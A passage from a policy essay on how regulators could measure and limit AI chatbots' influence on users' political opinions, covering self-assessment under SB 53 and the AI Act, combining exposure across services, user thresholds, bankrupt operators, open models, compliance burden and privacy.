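California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It does not require them to measure influence. Belli objects that both SB 53 and the AI Act rely mainly on self-assessment, because the company picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the outcome without outside confirmation. By contrast, European food law defines what "safe" means, and national authorities take their own samples. Influence is harder to regulate this way because no laboratory test can detect it in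 an answer about immigration.

### Exposure that nobody adds up

All these rules deal with one company, service or model at a time, although many people use several chatbots. Even if every company published its figures, the totals would be hard to combine. If three companies each reported that 30 million people had encountered the same claim, the number of different people could be from 30 million to 90 million.

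The companies would also have to count the same things, since the share of political conversations depends heavily on how a classifier defines politics. A regulator could set common definitions and recruit a panel of volunteers who donate their histories from every chatbot they use. The companies' figures would then show the scale of political use, while the panel would show how much the companies' users overlap.

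Thresholds based on the number of users leave out small products with intense use. Suppose a companion app has two million users who spend an hour a day on it, and a general chatbot has 45 million users who spend two minutes a day. The app accounts for two million hours of conversation a day and the chatbot for 1.5 million, but only the chatbot reaches the DSA's threshold. A service can also lose its designation when its audience falls below the threshold, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). A rule that counted hours as well as users might work better.

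A product can also stay in use after the company that had the duties has failed. Character.AI, which made companion chatbots popular with teenagers, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney was opening the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. Any record of which design features had harmed users would be most useful to the next owner, so a reporting duty should pass to whoever runs the product.

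Openly released models are the hardest to monitor. A company that offers such a model through its own website has logs and could report how many users it has, as Röttger and colleagues propose, but nobody has a record when someone runs the model on their own computer. Röttger and colleagues leave out private use because they expect it to add few users. That is reasonable for counting users, but it could miss a small group that someone deliberately targets with a modified model. Auditors can still test a published model as often as they like, and surveys can reach people whose conversations no company stores.

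### Burden and surveillance

Any such duty burdens products that do more good than harm. A false alarm could delay an update that gives people better medical information. Large companies can afford holdout tests and auditors more easily than their smaller competitors, which is one reason to apply the heaviest duties only to large audiences. Counting users adds little expense, since most providers probably do it already. Röttger and colleagues also worry that rules based on reach would bring in many more companies and distract regulators from the most dangerous capabilities. This is a serious objection in Europe, where the evaluation unit has 36 people.

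The stronger objection is about privacy. A record of which political arguments a chatbot has put to each user also indicates what those users think and worry about. Hackers could steal it, a government could demand it, and the company could use it to sell advertising. Belli notes that social media companies had to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, whereas people tell chatbots their secrets directly.

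Output audits, voluntary surveys and anonymous counts avoid most of this privacy problem. Following one person's exposure for months is more intrusive, so a company should probably do it only with volunteers. Refusing all analysis would not make the conversations private, because OpenAI already matches advertisements to what users discuss.

A government that can order a chatbot withdrawn for pushing opinions in the wrong direction can also use that power against opinions it dislikes. The risk is smaller if the law lets regulators demand measurements, publish them and hold a company to the trigger for action it announced in advance, but gives regulators no say over what the chatbot should answer.
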